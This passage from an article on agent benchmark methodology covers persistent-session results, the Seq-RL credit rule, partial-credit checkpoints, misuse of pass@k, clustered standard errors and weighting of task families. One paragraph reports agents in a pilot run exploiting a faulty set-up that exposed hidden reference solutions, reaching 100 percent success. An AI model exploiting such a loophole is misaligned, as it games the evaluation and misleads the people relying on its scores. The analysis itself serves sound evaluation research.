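| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

Mean success fell by an average of 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro, 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for GPT-5.4. Only two of DeepSeek's losses, on Search and SWE-Bench Pro, are statistically clear. The share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine comparisons, while the share solved at least once hardly changed. A likely reason is that each run builds up its own history, so the same task starts from a different situation in each run.

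Froger and colleagues illustrate this with an example that contains an error. For GPT-5.4 in persistent SWE-Bench Pro sessions, they report that 60.2 percent of tasks succeeded at least once and 36.9 percent succeeded in all three runs. Tasks that succeeded at least once but not every time can have at most two successes, so the mean success rate cannot exceed 52.4 percent, but they report 53.6. If the mean and the 60.2 percent are right, at least 40.4 percent of tasks succeeded every time, and that share fell by about 4 points at most, not 7.6. The other rows pass this check.

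### Reused scripts and a reused loophole

Agents in persistent sessions did less work per task, writing 20 to 60 percent less text. On SWE-Bench Pro, they inspected fewer files because they already knew the repository. On GAIA2, they wrote more scripts and kept them for later tasks.

One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records. Later tasks reused the script, so anyone beyond the 130th contact was missing from their searches too. Across 1,574 runs that fetched records page by page, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for scripts that checked they had everything. The comparison does not adjust for the model or task difficulty, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

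If an agent writes a script that helps with ten separate requests, the agent deserves credit for all ten, because ten requests have been met. But the ten successes are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the agent can write such a script. Froger and colleagues account for this by treating each whole session as one unit when they calculate uncertainty.

In a pilot run excluded from the results, the knowledge that agents reused was a loophole. A faulty set-up let them see the repository's hidden history, which contained the reference solutions. They discovered this during the early tasks, and by the third task their success rate was 100 percent. They were credited many times for one discovery. The loophole never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

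Resets prevent one discovery from inflating later scores, but they also hide how an agent handles what it left behind from earlier work. Keeping more of the conversation does not solve the problem. All three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro when they could retain up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000.

### Rewarding earlier tasks for later success

Froger and colleagues also trained a model, Muse Glimmer-30B, in persistent sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and has the model continue with six more tasks. Each task has its own reward rᵢ, which depends mainly on success and partly on whether the model made the right changes to the data. The reward used to train the model's work on task i is

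Rᵢ = 0.85 · rᵢ + 0.15 · (average of the later tasks' own rewards),

except that the last task simply gets R₆ = r₆. A success on task 6 therefore enters all six training rewards, while a success on task 1 enters only one. Adding up the weights gives the total influence of each task.

| Task | Weight in its own reward | Weight in earlier tasks' rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
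| 2 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.34 |

The rule thus credits one success more than once, but it only shifts credit between tasks, so the totals still add up to 6, as they would if each task received only its own reward. Each credit also goes to a different piece of work, since R₁ trains only what the model wrote during task 1. An ordinary return likewise credits an early action for a later reward. The model cannot increase its total reward by repeating a success, as it could in a loop.

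This arrangement encourages the model to leave useful files and accurate notes. If each task earned only its own reward, a script that stops at 130 contacts would not lower the model's reward as long as the current task needed only the first 130. Under Seq-RL, later failures lower the reward for the work that produced the script. The later tasks share a weight of only 0.15, so the model has no reason to sacrifice the current task for them. Averaging the later rewards instead of summing them also prevents early tasks from earning more just because more tasks follow.

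Some of this credit is undeserved, because earlier work receives a share of a later success even when it contributed nothing to it. Comparing eight continuations of each saved session should average out some, but not all, of this noise.

The measured benefit of sharing credit is small. In persistent sessions, it raised mean success from 90.1 to 92.5 percent on GAIA2 Search, from 84.6 to 86.3 on Execution and from 39.1 to 42.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Froger and colleagues call the evidence limited. Training with a long history helped more. On SWE-Bench Pro, the original model scored 25.6 percent in persistent sessions and 24.4 after training on isolated tasks. Training on single tasks that followed a long saved session raised the score to 41.3, nearly as high as the full method. The model trained with Seq-RL was still less consistent in persistent sessions, where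 it solved 28.8 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in all three runs, compared with 41.0 percent in fresh sessions.

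## One achievement split into several scored items

An agent can earn several points for one achievement even if it makes a single attempt from a clean start and repeats nothing. This happens when the evaluator scores several items that the same piece of work satisfies. The items may be checkpoints (milestones within a task), lines of a rubric (a grader's list of criteria), tests of a program, or whole tasks that differ only in detail.

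### Signing in twenty times

Suppose a benchmark has 20 office tasks with four equally weighted checkpoints each, and the first checkpoint is always to sign in to the company's website. An agent that can only sign in passes 20 of the 80 checkpoints and scores 25 percent without completing any task.

The table compares this agent with two more capable ones under four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Only signs in | Completes 5 tasks, signs in on the rest | Passes all but the last checkpoint on every task |
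|---|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints | 25% | 44% | 75% |
| Share of checkpoints, with signing in counted once overall | 2% | 26% | 67% |
| Half share of checkpoints, half completed tasks | 12.5% | 34% | 37.5% |
| Completed tasks | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Only the last rule ranks the agent that completes five tasks above the one that completes none. Whether that order is right depends on the final checkpoint. If all that remains is to press "send", a person can do that in seconds, so 20 finished reports are worth more than five sent ones. But if the final checkpoint is getting the figures right, the 20 reports are useless.

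The main argument for partial credit is that a score based on completed tasks cannot distinguish between agents that complete no tasks. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of model and software on KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent searches the web and turns its findings into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Six of the seven completed no tasks, but they passed between 13.6 and 46.7 percent of the individual checks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.6 percent when it received web pages only as text and 39.1 percent when it also received screenshots, an improvement that completion rates would not have shown.

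Checkpoints can also make grading more accurate. According to *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026), the developers of Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, found that checkpoint scores agreed with human judgements better than an overall verdict on each run did.

### Partial and full scores side by side

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, use the half-and-half rule from the table. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each checkpoint is worth a number of points. A task's score is

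0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0).

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3 percent of tasks and scored 39.3 percent. Under the formula, that score means it earned about 48 percent of the points overall and about a quarter of the points on tasks it did not complete.

Gill and colleagues publish one full and three partial scores for KNOWS. Their example task is a slide deck on the history of video games, with 22 checks grouped into four checkpoints: six for the title slide, eight for the content slides, four for the summary and four for the images. An agent that fails one check in each group would pass 18 of the 22 checks but complete no checkpoint. An agent that produces a perfect title slide and summary but nothing else would pass only 10 checks but complete two checkpoints.

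| Score | One mistake in each group | Perfect title and summary only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks passed | 82% | 45% |
| Average share passed per checkpoint | 80% | 50% |
| Checkpoints passed completely | 0% | 50% |
| Task completed | 0% | 0% |

A teacher would probably prefer the deck with four small mistakes, although it ranks last on the strictest partial score. Four mistakes can also make a deck unusable, for instance if text covers the pictures. The best agent on KNOWS was Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7. One of its decks passed 59 percent of the checks but only one checkpoint in seven, and Gill and colleagues judged it unusable.

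The next table shows the gap between partial and full scores on both benchmarks. The partial score is the share of points earned in TheAgentCompany, calculated from the published results, and the share of checks passed in KNOWS.

| Benchmark and agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 30.3% | 18 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o | 25% | 8.6% | 16 |
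| KNOWS, Comet | 64.7% | 2.7% | 62 |
| KNOWS, GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 46.7% | 0% | 47 |

The size of a gap depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides the task. An agent that passes each check 90 percent of the time, independently, would complete 66 percent of tasks with four checks but only 7 percent of tasks with 25 checks, about the average number in KNOWS. A larger gap therefore does not prove that an agent is worse at finishing tasks.

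Other 2026 benchmarks handle full completion in different ways. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate their own running time, reports that OSWorld 2.0 weights its checkpoints and counts a task as complete only if all of them pass, and that Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench also give partial credit but require the maximum score for completion. By contrast, *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which simulates a new employee's work, scores agents by the average share of checkpoints passed, with nothing extra for finishing.

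*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, scores each task by the weight of the checks passed, to credit partial competence on long tasks. The checks use several kinds of evidence, including the agent's commands and replies, saved files and the final state of the services. If the agent orders a cake, a check on the command and a check on the shop's records may credit the same action twice. A check that the delivery time is in the calendar covers separate work, because the agent could order the cake without recording it.

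### A tree of 8,316 requirements

Arranging scored items in a tree can stop long lists from dominating a score. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code. Each paper has a rubric that divides the work into smaller and smaller parts, ending with requirements that a grader can mark as passed or failed. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Each part's score is a weighted average of the scores of the parts directly below it.

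Suppose a project has four equally important parts, and one of them is split into ten requirements. That part would make up 77 percent of the score in a flat list of 13 equally weighted items, but only 25 percent in a tree. Starace and colleagues similarly keep long rubrics from dominating the benchmark by averaging over papers. One paper has 1,963 requirements, or 24 percent of the total, but contributes only 5 percent of the overall score.

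Several branches of a scoring tree can credit the same result. PaperBench has separate requirements for writing an experiment's code, running it and matching the published result. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the matching requirements alone would be enough to define a successful replication. They added the other two kinds so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

| | Overall score | Writing code | Running it | Matching results |
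|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, all 20 papers | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Although o1 is a model from 2024, its results show how the overall score can be misread as the share of findings reproduced. The model scored 24.4 percent, but the grader did not recognize any findings as reproduced. The human experts also earned most of their credit for code, so the rubric did not favour AI in particular.

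Credit for early work would be easier to defend if it predicted later success. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Code-only scores roughly indicate which papers an agent can reproduce, but they are a poor substitute for running the experiments.

### When one item depends on another

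Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics specify which requirements depend on which. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, does this. If a rubric line fails, every line that depends on it also counts as failed. The partial score is the share of lines that still pass, and the benchmark also reports a success rate.

This rule stops an agent from earning credit for a later step that has no valid basis, but it can count one failure several times. If four lines form a chain, an agent that fails only the first scores 0 percent, and an agent that fails only the last scores 75 percent.

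In tasks that depend on a final product, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) also awards the points for earlier checkpoints if the product is correct. An agent that produces the right spreadsheet gets credit for reading the input files even if the log contains no evidence that it did so.

An agent may produce a correct spreadsheet but fail the check for reading the inputs because it used an unexpected command. If the other three checkpoints depend on that one, the run scores 0 under the WebArena-Pro rule, 75 percent if the evaluator treats the checkpoints separately, and 100 percent under the wealth-management rule. The 100 percent score is the fairest here, because the agent could not have filled in the spreadsheet without reading the inputs. But in a task where the agent could have guessed or copied the answer, a correct result does not prove that it did the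 earlier work.

### Treating tests as attempts

Programmers often check one submission with many tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an evaluator enters those tests into the pass@k formula as if each were a separate attempt.

Suppose a program passes four of its ten tests. The formula asks how likely it is that five tests chosen at random include at least one that passed:

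1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976.

If another program passes two of its five tests, choosing five tests means choosing all of them, so the result is 1.0. Both programs pass 40 percent of their tests, and neither works. With 100 tests, the same pass rate would give 0.927. A program that passes only one of its five tests would also score 1.0.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the five tests as five separate chances to produce a working program, when they are all conditions that one program has to meet. The correct input is one attempt with no successes, which is too little data to estimate pass@5.

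Jiang and colleagues say this error is current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own software, CodeBench. In artificial data for three imaginary agents, the average score was 0.966 with the error and 0.042 without it. The gap depends on how they generated the data, so it does not show how far published scores are wrong. They call the corrected measure "reliability@5", which is misleading because the measure is pass@5.

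Jiang and colleagues also ran Claude Code once on each of five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It fixed one of the five bugs, or 20 percent, but passed an average of 80 percent of the tests. They present this as a sign that test pass rates overstate success. Their detailed results show that most of the tests already passed before the agent changed anything, which is a more basic problem.

| Task | Target tests repaired | Other tests still passing | Share of all tests passed | Share with no change to the code |
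|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12907 | 2 of 2 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 87% |
| 13033 | 0 of 1 | 20 of 20 | 95% | 95% |
| 13236 | 0 of 2 | 644 of 644 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 13398 | 0 of 4 | 63 of 68 | 88% | 94% |
| 13453 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 9 | 20% | 90% |
| Average | | | 80% | 93% |

An agent that submitted nothing would have scored 93 percent, more than Claude Code. Counting only the target tests would have given Claude Code 20 percent, equal to the share of bugs it fixed. The other tests are useful for detecting damage, but an agent should not earn points for leaving their results unchanged. SWE-MILE's potential avoids this by crediting repaired target tests and subtracting for damage.

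Doing nothing can score well on whole tasks too. Some requests in τ-bench's airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the rules, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues report in their checklist for agent benchmarks that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35 percent. Running an agent that does nothing costs very little and shows how much of a score requires no ability.

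### Near-duplicate tasks

Benchmark developers often write several versions of a task, for example by changing the topic of a presentation, translating a question or asking for a larger crossword. An agent that can do one version is more likely to do the others, so each further version adds less information than a new kind of task would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to account for this when estimating the uncertainty of an average score. The usual standard error assumes that every question is independent. For questions in related groups, or clusters, Miller uses

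SE²(clustered) = SE²(usual) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If an agent tends to do well on both questions in a pair or badly on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

When all clusters have the same size m and the correlation between scores within a cluster is r, the formula takes a simpler form. Each question has m − 1 relatives, each of which adds r times the variance of one question. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be with independent questions. The effective sample size, or the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is

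n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If 100 tasks come in families of ten and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent tasks is 100/5.5, or about 18. If the agent's average score is 60 percent, the standard error is 11.5 points, instead of the 4.9 points it would be if all 100 tasks were independent.

| 100 tasks, in families of | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
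| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 33 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 34 | 10 | 5 |

Adding more versions soon stops helping. Ten families with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than 20 independent tasks, however many versions each contains, and 1,000 tasks spread across those ten families are worth 19.8.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

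| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / usual error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information about a model's average score. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to precision, and so is the number of clusters.

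Clustered standard errors estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters, so they need a reasonable number of them. A benchmark with 100 tasks grouped into ten families has only ten clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on standard large-sample methods for small benchmarks, including those with clustered questions. It proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

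### How much a large family should count

Clustered standard errors widen the uncertainty around a score but don't change the score. If 16 of 20 tasks are crosswords, an agent that can do only crosswords scores 80 percent. To lower that score, an evaluator has to give each crossword less weight.

METR gives similar tasks less weight when it estimates time horizons. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR (2026) gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so the whole family has a weight of √n. A family of sixteen crosswords therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

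*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares the square-root rule with two simpler ones. Weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a randomly chosen task, and weighting families equally estimates performance on a randomly chosen family. The square-root rule is a compromise between them.

An evaluator who knows the correlation r between tasks in the same family can instead weight each family by its effective sample size. This gives all tasks equal weight when r is 0 and all families equal weight when r is 1. The next table applies all four rules to a benchmark of 16 crosswords and four unrelated tasks, using r = 0.5 to calculate the effective sample size.

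| Weighting | Crosswords' share of the total weight | Agent that solves only the crosswords | Agent that solves only the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Square root | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective sample size | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Equal families | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Weighting families by effective sample size would be the natural way to get the most precise average if all families were equally representative of the work of interest. But those weights depend on a correlation that has to be estimated from data and may differ between agents, so they could change whenever someone adds a new system. The square-root rule fixes the weights in advance, though they have no exact interpretation.

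In METR's data, the weighting may matter less than in the crossword example, because the 228 tasks belong to 79 families, an average of fewer than three each. Nguyen and Fithian proposed two ways of estimating time horizons, and both had better average scores than their baseline under all three weightings. One method replaces the weights with a separate difficulty adjustment for each family. Nguyen and Fithian also kept each family together when dividing the tasks into sets for fitting and testing, because otherwise a model fitted to one crossword could have appeared to predict the result on another.

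Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result. In the same data, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if attempts were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's length. METR's uncertainty estimates account for repetition across both related tasks and attempts. They come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result changes. METR resamples task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts.

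Whole datasets can also overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) analyses both public releases of METR's results, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so the paper does not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

### Ten crash reports and four faults

Security researchers and AI agents often search for faults by running a program on unusual inputs until it crashes. Thousands of these crashes may come from one fault. If an evaluator awards a point per crash report, an agent can earn more points by submitting the same fault with slightly different inputs.

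Suppose an agent submits ten crash reports caused by four faults. Fault A causes six crashes in three places. Fault B causes two crashes in a shared function that copies text, fault C causes one crash in the same function, and fault D causes one crash elsewhere.

| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Reports | 10 |
| Places where the program crashes | 5 |
| Separate repairs | 4 |
| Separate repairs, with one broad repair for B and C | 3 |

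Grouping crashes by location is easy to automate, but it counts fault A three times and faults B and C as one. These two errors partly cancel, so the total is nearly right.

Grouping inputs by repair is closer to what a developer means by a fault. The evaluator repairs one fault, reruns all the inputs and groups those that no longer crash. The grouping depends on the repair. A length check in the shared function might stop the crashes from both B and C without correcting the two pieces of code that pass it bad data. A repair that disabled the whole feature would merge all four faults. The evaluator therefore needs narrow repairs, and someone has to judge whether each one corrects the cause or only hides the crash.

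Failure counts can be inflated in the same way. Gill and colleagues broke down Comet's results on KNOWS by type of check and found that it did worst on an artifact's structure, such as the order of slides, passing 60.8 percent of those checks. But 84 of the 124 failures came from one original task for which Comet produced decks without the requested structure. No KNOWS task has more than 70 checks, so the 84 failures must include some from variants of that task. If they counted as ten failures instead, the pass rate would be about 79 percent, and Comet would no longer do worse on structure than on layout or judgements of content.

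### What each correction can miss

Merging items is correct when one piece of work satisfies all of them, but it hides real differences when the items only look alike. Merging the ten language versions of each MGSM problem would leave 250 items. The full set has an effective sample size of about 710, which implies a correlation of only about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. A model that solves a problem in English may fail it in another language, so solving it in both is a further achievement. Signing in 20 times also deserves more than one point if the 20 tasks use websites with different security procedures.

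Weighting by family is gentler because every version still affects the score, but it depends on how the developer defines a family. A broad family, such as "spreadsheets", would reduce the credit for unrelated skills, and a narrow one, such as "five-by-five crosswords", would leave most duplicates at full weight. The developer should define families before testing any agents, so that nobody can choose a grouping that favours a particular system.

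Requiring full completion prevents signing in from earning a quarter of the score, but it makes the result sensitive to grader mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 1 percent of correct items, independently, perfect work with 25 items passes 78 percent of the time. With an error rate of 5 percent, it passes 28 percent of the time. An expert who reviewed 100 automatic verdicts on KNOWS agreed with 82 of them. Some of the other 18 may be undeserved passes, so this figure does not show how many complete tasks the graders wrongly failed. Gill and colleagues did confirm that, for every task, a correct human solution passes all the checks.

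Scoring only full completion also doesn't fix the problem of duplicate tasks, because an agent that completes 16 crosswords still gets credit for 16 tasks. Publishing the partial score beside the full one stops readers from mistaking partial progress for finished work, but both scores still count the duplicates separately. An evaluator with both near-duplicate tasks and easy checkpoints therefore needs to weight each family of similar tasks as well as publish both scores. Comparing the partial score with that of an agent that does nothing, or only signs in, would show how much of it reflects progress on the work itself.
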